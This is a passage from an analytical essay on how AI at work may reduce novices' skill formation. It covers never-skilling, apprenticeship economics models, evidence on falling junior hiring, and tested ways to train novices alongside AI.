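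So how people use AI probably matters. But these experiments compare better and worse ways of using AI, and even the better ways may be no better than not using it. In Bastani's study, the students with hints did only as well as students who had practised alone. Tools that teachers design for a course may do more. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on exams designed to prevent AI use.

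The support agents don't fit this explanation well, because their AI supplied answers and the people who followed it most closely seemed to learn most. Perhaps the answers were what they needed to learn. The AI had learned its suggestions from the company's best agents, so each suggestion showed a beginner what a good reply looks like, and the customer's reaction soon showed whether it worked. A student who copies the answer to a fraction problem without reading the steps learns much less.

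Prior knowledge may matter too. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people without AI did better at every level of programming experience, but they all knew enough Python to work through problems on their own. In a pilot study, several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio, and the researchers added hints to prevent this. People learn from struggling only if they can get through it. The Middlebury students knew almost nothing about their topics, so they may have needed an explanation more than a challenge.

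The students also had to stay in the room, so AI couldn't save them time. Contractor and Reyes say that students who do save time in other settings might spend it on something other than learning. Shen and Tamkin told the developers in their study to finish as fast as they could, which is closer to how most offices work.

Ordinary homework shows more clearly what happens when people are free to stop early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their scores rose on later unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. The study was observational and much else changed in those years, but it is hard to think of a reason other than AI why the two sets of scores would move in opposite directions.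 In another study, of Chinese secondary students, the loss from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest.

Most of the experiments are also very short. The fraction problems took about 15 minutes, and the consultants at BCG who retained nothing from GPT-4 had used it for a few hours at most. One of the longest delays before a test was 45 days, in a 2025 experiment by André Barcaui with 120 undergraduates. Those who had studied with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test than those who had studied traditionally. These experiments can't show whether small losses add up over the years it takes a novice to become a specialist, or disappear once people have to work without help.

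They also tested different skills. The Middlebury students answered multiple-choice questions about facts and concepts, which AI explains well. The support agents needed to reply quickly. A future checker needs to notice errors in work that looks right, and the closest test of that in these studies was Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions, on which the AI users did worst. An average test score could hide a loss in this skill, as Nadia's lists would. An experiment aimed at checkers would train people with and without AI, later give both groups contracts or forecasts with planted errors, and compare their detection and false alarm rates.

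### Never-skilling

Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it, whereas deskilling is the loss of a skill the person already had. The Polish colonoscopy doctors already had decades of experience, but a medical student who has always had AI suggest the diagnosis may never learn to reach one alone.

Researchers led from Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore brought the term "never-skilling" to wide attention with *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*, a 2026 article in Nature Medicine. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) describes three ways they propose it could happen. AI may supply the answers, so students never learn to reason through a case. Students may not learn when to trust the AI and when to verify its answers. They may also stop monitoring their own thinking, and so fail to notice when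 they are unsure.

The exam results in school mathematics are good evidence for the first of these outside medicine. The second matters most for checking, but it is hard to attribute to AI because novices misjudge themselves without it too. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95 percent overestimated how well they had done. The question is whether AI stops novices from getting better at judging themselves, perhaps because they see fewer of their own mistakes.

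Nobody has shown that never-skilling happens to doctors in training. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* calls the Nature Medicine article "a risk model and research agenda", which seems fair. The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. For example, Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning in it.

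The anecdotes are still worth taking seriously because something very similar has already happened without AI. The surgical residents who qualified with hardly any practice on the robot never acquired the skill in the first place, and their certificates didn't show that it was missing.

Tsim and colleagues argue that never-skilling happens one task at a time, when a learner hands over something they needed to do themselves, rather than to a whole year of students at once. The same student may gain from using AI on the next task. This view fits the experiments better than a general warning about AI does. It also means the problem is harder to police, because a hospital can ban AI for first-year trainees more easily than it can supervise each decision to use it.

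Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling, because a doctor who never learned a skill has no earlier, better performance to compare against. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial had this problem with its less experienced doctors, who were still learning. Only a comparison with similar doctors who trained without AI could have shown whether AI helped them or held them back, and people who train without AI are getting hard to find. More than 80 percent of Middlebury's students already used AI when Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment. In a 2026 survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5 percent of doctors in training used AI for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1 percent had never had any formal instruction in it.

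## Who pays for training when AI does junior work

All the experiments on learning studied people who already had a place to learn. In most professions that place is a junior job, which an employer offers only if it thinks doing so is worthwhile. Nadia's law firm hired her because a client would pay for the review of 300 contracts, and she learned the trade by reviewing them. If an AI system does the review, the firm can still teach her, but it earns much less from her while she learns.

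### Work as payment for training

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker explained why employers hesitate to pay for general training, which teaches skills that are just as useful to other employers. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 turning a graduate into a competent commercial lawyer. A rival that has spent nothing on her training can offer her a competent lawyer's salary, and the first firm must match it or lose her. Either way, the first firm doesn't get its $200,000 back. Becker argued that workers pay for general training themselves, for example by accepting low wages while they learn (Garicano and Rayo, 2013, *Relational Knowledge Transfers*).

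In the apprenticeship bargain, which is very old, a junior trades cheap labour for a senior's training. Fudenberg and Rayo (2017), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, quote Adam Smith's observation that apprentices who cannot give their master money "give time". In a modern law firm, clients pay for the junior's work. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a post by the economist Luis Garicano, says firms can bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If Nadia spends half an hour on each contract at $500 an hour, her 300 contracts bring in $75,000. She accepts a salary well below what she brings in because the job also teaches her.

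Novices seldom have another way to pay for training. Most have little money, and Ide points out that they can't easily borrow against expertise because a lender can't repossess it.

Under this bargain, drudgery may be what trainees give in return for their training, which complicates the earlier point that a machine could take it over with little loss to anyone's education. Fudenberg and Rayo cite a study from the early 1990s in which trainee surgeons spent about 95 to 100 hours a week in the hospital, roughly 20 of them on menial tasks. Those tasks probably taught them little surgery but were useful to the hospital. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo, Garicano's co-author, said that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

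Becker's argument is strongest when every employer can see what a worker knows and is free to hire them. In real labour markets, a town may have only one big law firm, or a firm's rivals may be unable to tell how well it has trained its juniors. Garicano and Rayo mention a large literature on how such obstacles let firms recover some of what they spend on general training. So some firms would keep training people even if juniors produced nothing, though presumably fewer than do now.

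Employers can see the danger of replacing juniors with AI, but this doesn't help much, because each firm can still hope that its competitors will do the training. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, who called the idea "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because in ten years nobody would have learned anything.

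### Why seniors teach slowly

Garicano and Rayo (2017) study the bargain between a senior and a junior without AI. The senior chooses how fast to teach, and the junior can leave at any time. If the senior teaches everything on the first day, the junior leaves and the senior gets nothing. If the senior teaches too slowly, the junior doesn't produce much. The most profitable arrangement is an apprenticeship in which the junior gets some knowledge free at the start and earns the rest by working.

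In a simplified version, teaching costs nothing and the junior's effort is free. Knowledge is measured by what it lets a person produce in a year, and someone fully trained produces *X* a year. Training lasts *T* years, during which the junior earns only enough to live on, and the interest rate is *r*.

A junior who leaves at time *t* with knowledge *x*(*t*) can produce that much every year from then on, which is worth *x*(*t*) ÷ *r*. A junior who stays to the end will have *X* ÷ *r*, but only after another *T* − *t* years, so it is worth less today. The senior teaches as much as possible without making it attractive to leave, which means keeping the two values equal:

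*x*(*t*) = *X* × exp(−*r*(*T* − *t*)).

The junior's knowledge therefore grows at the interest rate. Since the senior discounts future output at the same rate, the two effects cancel, and each year of the junior's work is worth *X* × exp(−*rT*) in today's money. Over the whole apprenticeship the senior gets

*T* × *X* × exp(−*rT*).

A longer apprenticeship gives the senior more years of labour, but the junior knows less in each of them. The product of years and knowledge is greatest when *T* = 1/*r*. Substituting this into the formula for knowledge gives an opening gift of *X*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. The junior therefore starts at roughly 37 percent of a graduate's output and earns the remaining knowledge by working.

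At an interest rate of 20 percent, the training lasts five years. At 5 percent it lasts twenty, which is longer than almost any real apprenticeship. Fudenberg and Rayo show that training gets shorter if the senior also makes the junior work inefficiently hard at skilled tasks, as law firms and hospitals arguably do. The model's durations are less useful than its explanation of why training can take longer than learning requires, which is that the senior teaches slowly to collect payment.

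### When a junior has to start above the AI

Suppose an AI system can now do, almost for free, anything that a person with knowledge *A* can do. The work of a junior who knows less than *A* is then worth nothing, so the senior's opening gift of knowledge must bring the junior up to at least *A*.

If *X* ÷ *A* is greater than *e*, the old opening gift, *X*/*e*, was already above *A*, and nothing has to change. If the ratio is smaller, the senior has to give away more at the start and has less left to sell. The training then lasts only ln(*X* ÷ *A*) ÷ *r* years, the time knowledge takes to grow from *A* to *X* at the interest rate *r*.

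This matches the central result of *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), which calls the ratio the expertise leverage ratio. When the ratio is above *e*, the bargain is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI, and the length of training doesn't change. When it is below *e*, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI threaten what the paper calls "wholesale career collapse".

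Here is the simplified version applied to a law firm where a fully trained lawyer produces $300,000 a year and the interest rate is 20 percent.

| What the AI can produce in a year | Ratio | Junior's starting level | Length of training | Value to the senior today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | $110,000 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $100,000 | 3 | $110,000 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $125,000 | 2.4 | $125,000 | 4.4 years | $547,000 |
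| $250,000 | 1.2 | $250,000 | 11 months | $228,000 |

At a ratio of 3, the old path starts above the AI and doesn't change. At 2.4 it starts below the AI and has to change, but the senior loses less than 1 percent. So the bargain starts to change when the ratio falls below *e*, but the senior's loss becomes large only as the AI gets close to the graduate's level. If recruiting and supervising Nadia costs the partners $250,000, they would still train her at a ratio of 2.4 but not at 1.2.

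AI can also make graduates more productive. If the AI produces $160,000 a year on its own and raises a trained lawyer's output from $300,000 to $400,000, the ratio of the lawyer's output to the AI's is 2.5. That is below *e*, yet the senior gets $733,000, more than before AI. In this version, a ratio above *e* is therefore enough to protect the bargain but isn't necessary. Rayo described the outcome to Kellogg Insight as a race between the floor, what a junior must know to be useful, and the ceiling, what a fully trained person can do.

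It isn't entirely clear what the ratio should compare, because Garicano and Rayo define it differently in two abstracts of the paper. In one, it is a graduate's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. In the other, it is a graduate's output with AI divided by what the AI produces alone. The two ratios are about the same if a novice who barely outperforms the AI produces about as much as it does, but they could differ a lot if that novice also gets help from the AI. Kellogg Insight recommends the second comparison to companies, probably because they can measure an AI system's output more easily than they can find someone who is just better than one.

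I'd be wary of relying on either version to the first decimal place.

The number *e* comes from assuming that both sides discount the future at the same constant rate and that the senior can hand over knowledge instantly and for free. The last assumption matters most here. Raising the opening gift from $110,000 to $125,000 takes no time in the model, but Nadia had to read a few hundred contracts to learn that much. If the AI has taken the easy contracts, someone has to pay for her training until she can start paying for it herself.

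The simplified version also counts everything the junior produces as the senior's gain. If AI could do the same work for free, the firm gains only the difference in value between the junior's work and the AI's. Counted that way, the senior's profit would fall even at a ratio of 3, unless AI also made graduates more productive.

### The same number of jobs, with weaker mentors

Garicano and Rayo model one senior and one junior, while Ide models a whole economy and finds that automating junior work can slow growth even if every junior keeps a job.

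Suppose there are six juniors and three mentors of different ability, and each junior ends up as skilled as their mentor. At first a project needs three juniors, so the best mentor trains three, the second-best trains three, and the weakest has nobody to train. Then a machine takes over a third of the routine work, and each project needs only two juniors. Each mentor, including the weakest, now trains two. All six juniors still have jobs, and three projects get done instead of two. But only two juniors, instead of three, become as good as the best mentor, and two become only as good as the weakest.

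In Ide's model, output grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

*n*^*θ*,

where *n* is the number of novices each working expert needs, and *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest. Automation lowers *n*. In his illustration, *n* falls from 1.7 to 1.2 with *θ* at 0.5, so growth per period drops from about 30 percent to about 10 percent. Output is 68 percent higher than it would otherwise have been when the machines arrive, then loses about 16 percent per period relative to the path without them. The two paths meet after roughly three periods, or thirty years if a period lasts ten, as his discount rate suggests. From then on the automated economy is behind, though it is still growing.

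Employers don't prevent this loss of training because the best mentors can't charge juniors what it is worth. A junior's wage can't fall below zero, so a top expert who replaces a junior with a machine ignores part of what that junior would have earned later. Ide finds that society would have been better off without the new machines if it gives enough weight to future generations.

Automation can instead speed up growth if it lets the best experts take on more work. Suppose the best mentor used to run one project with three juniors and can now supervise two projects with two juniors each. Four juniors then learn from the best mentor instead of three. Ide calls this a scale effect. He thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, perhaps because AI doesn't yet save experts much time or because their attention limits how much they can take on. Technologies that create new work for juniors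 also raise growth in his model.

The weakest assumption is that novices learn an expert's tacit knowledge only by working with that expert. The customer-support system described earlier passed on the best agents' way of answering to beginners who had perhaps never met them. If AI can do this for harder skills, a junior with a mediocre mentor loses less. Also, nobody has shown that AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors. Ide mentions reports, which he calls anecdotal, of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. There is better evidence that recessions redirect young workers in this way, with lasting effects on their earnings and skills.

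### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues leave out mentors and wages and simply count practice. They call the loss of training that follows from automating entry-level work the "Missing Junior Loop". Their equation for the stock of human experience, *S*, is

change in *S* = *δ* × *Tₑ*^*γ* × (*Tₘ* + *σTₛ*)^(1−*γ*) − *d* × *S*.

*Tₑ* is time spent in education, *Tₘ* is time spent on routine work, and *Tₛ* is time spent practising in simulations. The fidelity of the simulations, *σ*, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0.5, two simulated hours replace one real hour. *γ* is the importance of theory relative to practice, *δ* is the speed of learning, and *d* is the rate at which experience disappears as people retire or forget.

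Suppose *γ* is 0.4, nobody uses simulations, and AI halves the time juniors spend on routine work. Juniors then add new experience 34 percent more slowly, because 0.5^0.6 is about 0.66. The total stock of experience eventually shrinks by the same 34 percent. But if 4 percent of experience disappears each year, the stock is only about 6 percent lower after five years and 19 percent lower after twenty. A firm could halve its juniors' practice and see hardly any effect on its ability to check work while most managers stay in their jobs.

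These numbers are invented, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate real ones. The equation also builds in answers to much of what is in dispute. It multiplies education by practice, so under it someone who only studies learns nothing, however good the course. Like Ide's main model, it also treats all routine work as equally instructive.

### A lost cohort or a permanent change

A firm that stops hiring juniors eventually runs short of seniors and has to hire juniors again. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, whether this corrects the problem depends on what AI does.

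A firm with 80 seniors, of whom 10 percent leave each year, needs eight new ones a year. If a junior has an 8 percent chance each year of qualifying and staying, the firm needs 100 juniors to supply them. This ratio of juniors to seniors doesn't depend on productivity. If AI doubles everyone's output and the firm has no more work than before, it will end up with 40 seniors and 50 juniors, in the same proportion.

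The transition is the hard part. On the first day the firm still has 80 seniors, and if each does twice as much as a junior, they can now do all the work themselves. The firm has no work for juniors until about two years of departures have reduced the number of seniors. By then no new seniors are coming through, so it hires many juniors at once, which may lead to another glut. Friebel and colleagues call the people who arrive during the hiring freeze a "lost cohort", while those who arrive just after it do unusually well.

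If AI instead helps juniors qualify faster, the change is permanent. If their chance of qualifying doubles to 16 percent, 50 juniors are enough to replace the departures among 80 seniors. The firm changes from a pyramid, with more juniors than seniors, to what consultants call a diamond, with fewer. It doesn't necessarily lose expertise, since it has as many seniors as before. But this requires AI to speed up learning, and experiments on whether it does have had mixed results.

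Friebel and colleagues are more hopeful than Catalini and colleagues mainly because juniors in their model still have useful work to do once the surplus of seniors has gone. If AI can do all of that work too, even a shortage of seniors won't make juniors worth hiring for their current output. Firms might still hire juniors to train them as seniors, especially if the skills are specific to the firm and rivals can't use them. If the skills are general, firms face Becker's problem that rivals can hire away the workers they train.

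Two other models from 2026 concern what people learn at work. Ide reports that Afrouzi and colleagues study how automation and new tasks affect learning on the job and the step from worker to manager. Acemoglu and colleagues show how AI agents can replace people's effort to learn and so erode society's shared knowledge. This harm can occur even if no one loses a junior job.

### What has happened to junior hiring

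The best-known evidence that employers need fewer juniors is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

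Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Measured the same way, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

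Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers comes mostly from employers hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or allow for rising interest rates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also give good reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI affects exactly the jobs graduates do. Some of the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. In a summary of the study, they note that the gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, mostly because of education, health care and public administration.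 They describe the results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

If juniors pay for their training by working for low wages, and AI makes their work less valuable, they could in principle accept even lower wages to keep their places. So far, the number of junior jobs has fallen but base pay has not. We would expect this if wages can't fall far enough to preserve those jobs, as in Ide's model, but employers may also find it easier to hire fewer people than to offer them less.

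Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't gives better evidence of whether AI reduces junior employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger did this with the résumés of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. Ide reports that junior employment at firms adopting generative AI fell by 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and one that is short of money might buy an AI system and stop hiring graduates for that same reason. The comparison would then overstate AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that in such studies it is also hard to measure which firms have adopted AI and to account for effects on firms that haven't.

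According to Ide, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had spread widely in Denmark and changed how people divided up their tasks, but had little measurable effect on earnings. Friebel and colleagues report that early-career employment did decline there, but that firms adopting AI mostly reorganised work rather than cutting staff. This weakens the case that adoption caused the decline. It doesn't rule out an effect elsewhere, since American employers can generally cut staff more easily, or a later effect, since firms that reorganise work now may hire fewer people in future.

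Other results are mixed too. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says several researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year, so any decline before then must have had another cause. Ide cites a Brazilian study in which AI seemed to displace young workers from administrative jobs but help them in production jobs. Ide also cites an American study that found gains in employment and wages for young workers.

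AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American occupations, though by how much is uncertain. These studies don't show how much expertise has been lost as a result, because none of them measured what anyone learned. Payroll records look the same whether a firm's ten junior hires work alongside the partners or confirm an AI system's lists. Nor do they show whether a missing job would have trained a future specialist or someone who would have left the profession after two years.

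The studies also don't follow the people who weren't hired. A graduate who would have joined Nadia's firm might now be at a small practice, reading contracts by hand and learning more than Nadia does, or might have given up on law. To find out, researchers would have to trace graduates from before and after the change, wherever they ended up, and some years later give them the same contracts to check without AI.

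## Ways to train novices alongside AI

Reviewing 300 contracts gave Nadia corrections, practice, doubtful cases to judge and a seat in the partner's meeting, and the client paid for all of it. If an AI system reviews the contracts instead, the firm has to provide these things separately. Researchers have tested replacements for the corrections and the practice, and a few for the judging. Most schemes for keeping novices close to specialists are still proposals.

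### Tutors that hold back the answer

In the school mathematics experiment, limiting GPT-4 to hints avoided the harm that unrestricted use caused, and several AI tutors now take the same approach.

One of the most encouraging results comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. In autumn 2023, the lecturer Gregory Kestin and his colleagues randomly assigned fewer than 200 students either to attend class or to study the same topic in their dorms with an AI tutor. The next week the groups swapped. According to The Hechinger Report, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The tutor had the correct solutions but revealed them one step at a time, kept its replies to a few sentences, and encouraged students to try each step first. Kestin's classes were a demanding comparison because students in them work on problems together and get feedback.

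But the trial, published in 2025, covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards, so it can't show what they remembered later. The researchers also scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom. Without scheduling and supervision, students may hardly use a tutor.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students who were behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In randomly chosen grades, students spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student past 2 or 3 percent of the others. The estimated gain for students who took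 part for a full year was up to 0.14 standard deviations.

Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI predict about the same gains, so Khanmigo may have added little. Nearly all the students tried it, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and only 17 percent of the time after getting something wrong in an exercise. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts.

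Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is getting students to use the tutor. That is probably only part of the problem. In a small companion experiment, they required randomly chosen students to use an AI tutor after mistakes. This improved the students' answers to the next question, but the gain a week later was small and uncertain. Still, the Tennessee programme cost about $15 per student per year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring, so even a small gain could be good value.

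Surgery is closer to the work of a future specialist. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a systematic review, combined four studies with 268 participants learning surgical skills on simulators. Those with AI tutors got slightly higher ratings for technique than those taught by human experts, though the review rates this evidence as low-certainty. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three trials with 281 medical students who had never operated. The AI tutor did better than the human in one trial and about equally well in another. A simulator can measure how a student moves the instruments, which gives the tutor something definite to correct, but a contract review offers much less to measure.

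### Showing learners how they use AI

Instead of restricting the AI, a firm could tell novices how their use of it affects their practice. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried this with 704 adults in the UK who practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most had a chatbot that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only on request. After each problem, some of them saw a short note on how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next, with no instruction to use it less.

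| Condition | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with notes | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for doing more of the work | 15% | 58% |
| AI with notes and points | 10% | 64% |

The notes seem to have helped, but the evidence is borderline. Maier and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and got a p-value of 0.03. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. With the notes, people reached only about the level of those who had never had AI. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome, although they weren't worth any money.

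The chatbot by itself did no detectable harm in this study, perhaps because people had to ask for the answer. Fewer than 40 percent of those with the ordinary version asked for it. Making guidance the default may therefore be the easiest measure for an employer to copy.

### Practice on simulated clients

AI can also simulate patients for novice counsellors to practise with. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novices had a 75-minute session with simulated patients by text. Half of them only practised, while the other half also had an AI model comment on each reply and suggest a better one.

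| Skill | Change after practice alone | Change after practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 9.6 points worse | 5.4 points better (could be chance) |
| Reflecting back what the patient said | No improvement | 3.6 points better |
| Asking good questions | No improvement | 6.6 points better |
| Avoiding poor suggestions | 5.9 points better | 5.5 points better (could be chance) |

So practice without feedback improved one skill and damaged another. According to the researchers, the simulated patients were sceptical of counsellors' solutions, so counsellors learned to offer fewer bad ones. But the patients responded much the same way with or without empathy, so counsellors showed less of it. If this explanation is right, trainees learn to do whatever the simulated characters reward. If a simulated client were delighted by 90 percent accuracy, for example, analysts would learn to make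 circular forecasts.

The counsellors who practised alone also became more confident in their listening and questioning, although those skills hadn't measurably improved. Asking them whether the simulator was working would therefore have misled an employer.

The study has limits. Everyone practised, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the software. The final test used another simulated patient, and the AI models that scored it were only moderately accurate for some skills.

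*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) later tested the system in a real course, following 25 graduate students for five weeks. In this micro-randomised design, the system randomly chose one of four kinds of review for the student after every practice conversation. Students gave the highest ratings when they got AI feedback and had to compare the AI's suggested replies with their own, line by line. They rated this 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.6 for general reflection without feedback. In 10 of the 17 replies they reviewed this way, they combined the AI's suggestion with their own wording instead of just copying it.

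However, the students asked fewer strong questions in the session after the review they liked best. The researchers suggest that the students may have been trying techniques the scoring didn't cover, which is possible because the course had moved beyond basic listening skills. The result could also be chance, since the trial compared three kinds of review with the fourth on four skills. The trial also can't show whether practice alone helps, because the students practised under every condition.

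### Attempting the work before seeing the AI's answer

Nadia could review a contract herself and then open the AI's version. Teachers have used a similar method for years, giving students a problem before showing them how to solve it, so that students find out what they don't know by trying and failing. *DIY productive failure* (2019) compared this method with well-designed active teaching in a large biology course and reported that students who tried the problems first performed better. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur's *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) pooled 53 studies and found an average gain of 0.36 standard deviations over teaching first.

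Novices may also learn less from an AI's version if they can't yet do the work themselves. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones.

The most direct test with AI was disappointing, though. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 552 American adults to different ways of practising judging ten health claims. Some saw the AI's verdict first, while others saw the evidence first and committed to a view. About eight days later, 474 of them judged sixteen new claims without the AI's verdict. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better, and may have done slightly worse. The AI had always been right during practice, so seeing its verdict first was like studying a worked example. The result might have been different if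 the AI had made mistakes for people to catch.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first made them more independent of the AI, but not necessarily better at judging its advice. It may still be worth doing in training, because the attempt gives the novice and a mentor something to discuss.

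### Finding planted errors

Planted errors could give novices experience they don't get when a good AI system makes few mistakes. They would see many errors in a short time and learn at once which ones they had missed. Some evidence for this comes from fields other than office work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, having shown that people miss rare targets, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep finding targets when they became rare again. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots in a simulator. Pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable problems coped better with a surprise than those whose training was predictable. Employers should therefore probably vary the planted errors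 and not announce when they are coming.

Teaching people about AI's errors has had mixed results. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts got better at spotting AI-generated images after 30 minutes of training. The share of their comments that named a specific clue rose from 33 to 42 percent. But the study compared the analysts' results only with their own results from before the training, and five images in the final test had also appeared in the training. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that lessons on where a language model fails made people better at predicting its failures in ten subjects and worse in four.

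Seeing errors can also make people use AI less without making them better at telling when it is wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw AI-made diagrams with error rates of 10, 30 or 50 percent. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. A training exercise should therefore include plenty of correct outputs and count false alarms as well as missed errors.

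### Periods without AI

The simplest method is to withhold the AI for a while. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proofs in which 75 randomly chosen students got access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. Before the others got access, the 75 scored 2.6 points higher on homework, after adjustment for earlier scores. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the students who had waited averaged 71.5. That difference could be chance, so there was no clear sign that waiting affected how much students learned.

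Working unaided also lets novices make their own mistakes. In error management training, learners explore a task with little guidance and are told that mistakes are a useful part of learning. Nina Keith and Michael Frese pooled 24 studies of this method in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008), many of which taught people to use software. Learners did slightly worse during the training than people trained in other ways, but better afterwards, by 0.80 standard deviations on new kinds of task and 0.20 on familiar ones. That is promising for training checkers, because the hardest errors for them to catch are the ones nobody has shown them before.

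*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI assistants designed to leave the attempting and revising to the learner.

### Keeping novices near specialists

Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes that law firms and consultancies train graduates the way hospitals train doctors. Junior lawyers would shadow negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and gradually lead cases, while mentors discussed their decisions with them. Learning would take priority over billing clients.

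A medical residency lets novices watch the work, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will let them do it. The surgical trainees who got only a few minutes at the robot's controls were residents. A law firm that copied the model would need to count how often its residents made decisions, as well as how many meetings they attended.

Rousse and Scapini propose "AI-calibrated apprenticeship". A novice accountant would compare the AI's output with known examples, hear from a mentor why it was good or bad, and work out the causes of the AI's failures, without having to do every reconciliation by hand. They also want employers to create protected junior roles and keep shared libraries of AI failures. Much of this resembles the tested methods, but nobody has tested the full combination. Rousse and Scapini say novices need "enough first-order training" before they start, and how much is enough may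 be the hardest question.

Both proposals need many good mentors, and AI may help weaker mentors. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which giving human tutors live suggestions from a language model raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, with the largest gains among students of the least experienced tutors. If the same is true at work, a junior assigned to a mediocre mentor would lose less than Ide's model predicts.

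### Who could pay

Because rivals can hire away the people a firm has trained, firms may provide too little of this training unless they get outside funding or can recover the cost.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Public subsidy | Taxpayers | It may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway |
| Levy on employers | Employers that train too little to reclaim it | Firms may relabel other training to get their money back |
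| Loan to the novice | The novice | The job may have disappeared by the time repayments start |
| Agreement to stay or repay | The employer if the novice stays, the novice if they leave | It can trap people in bad jobs |

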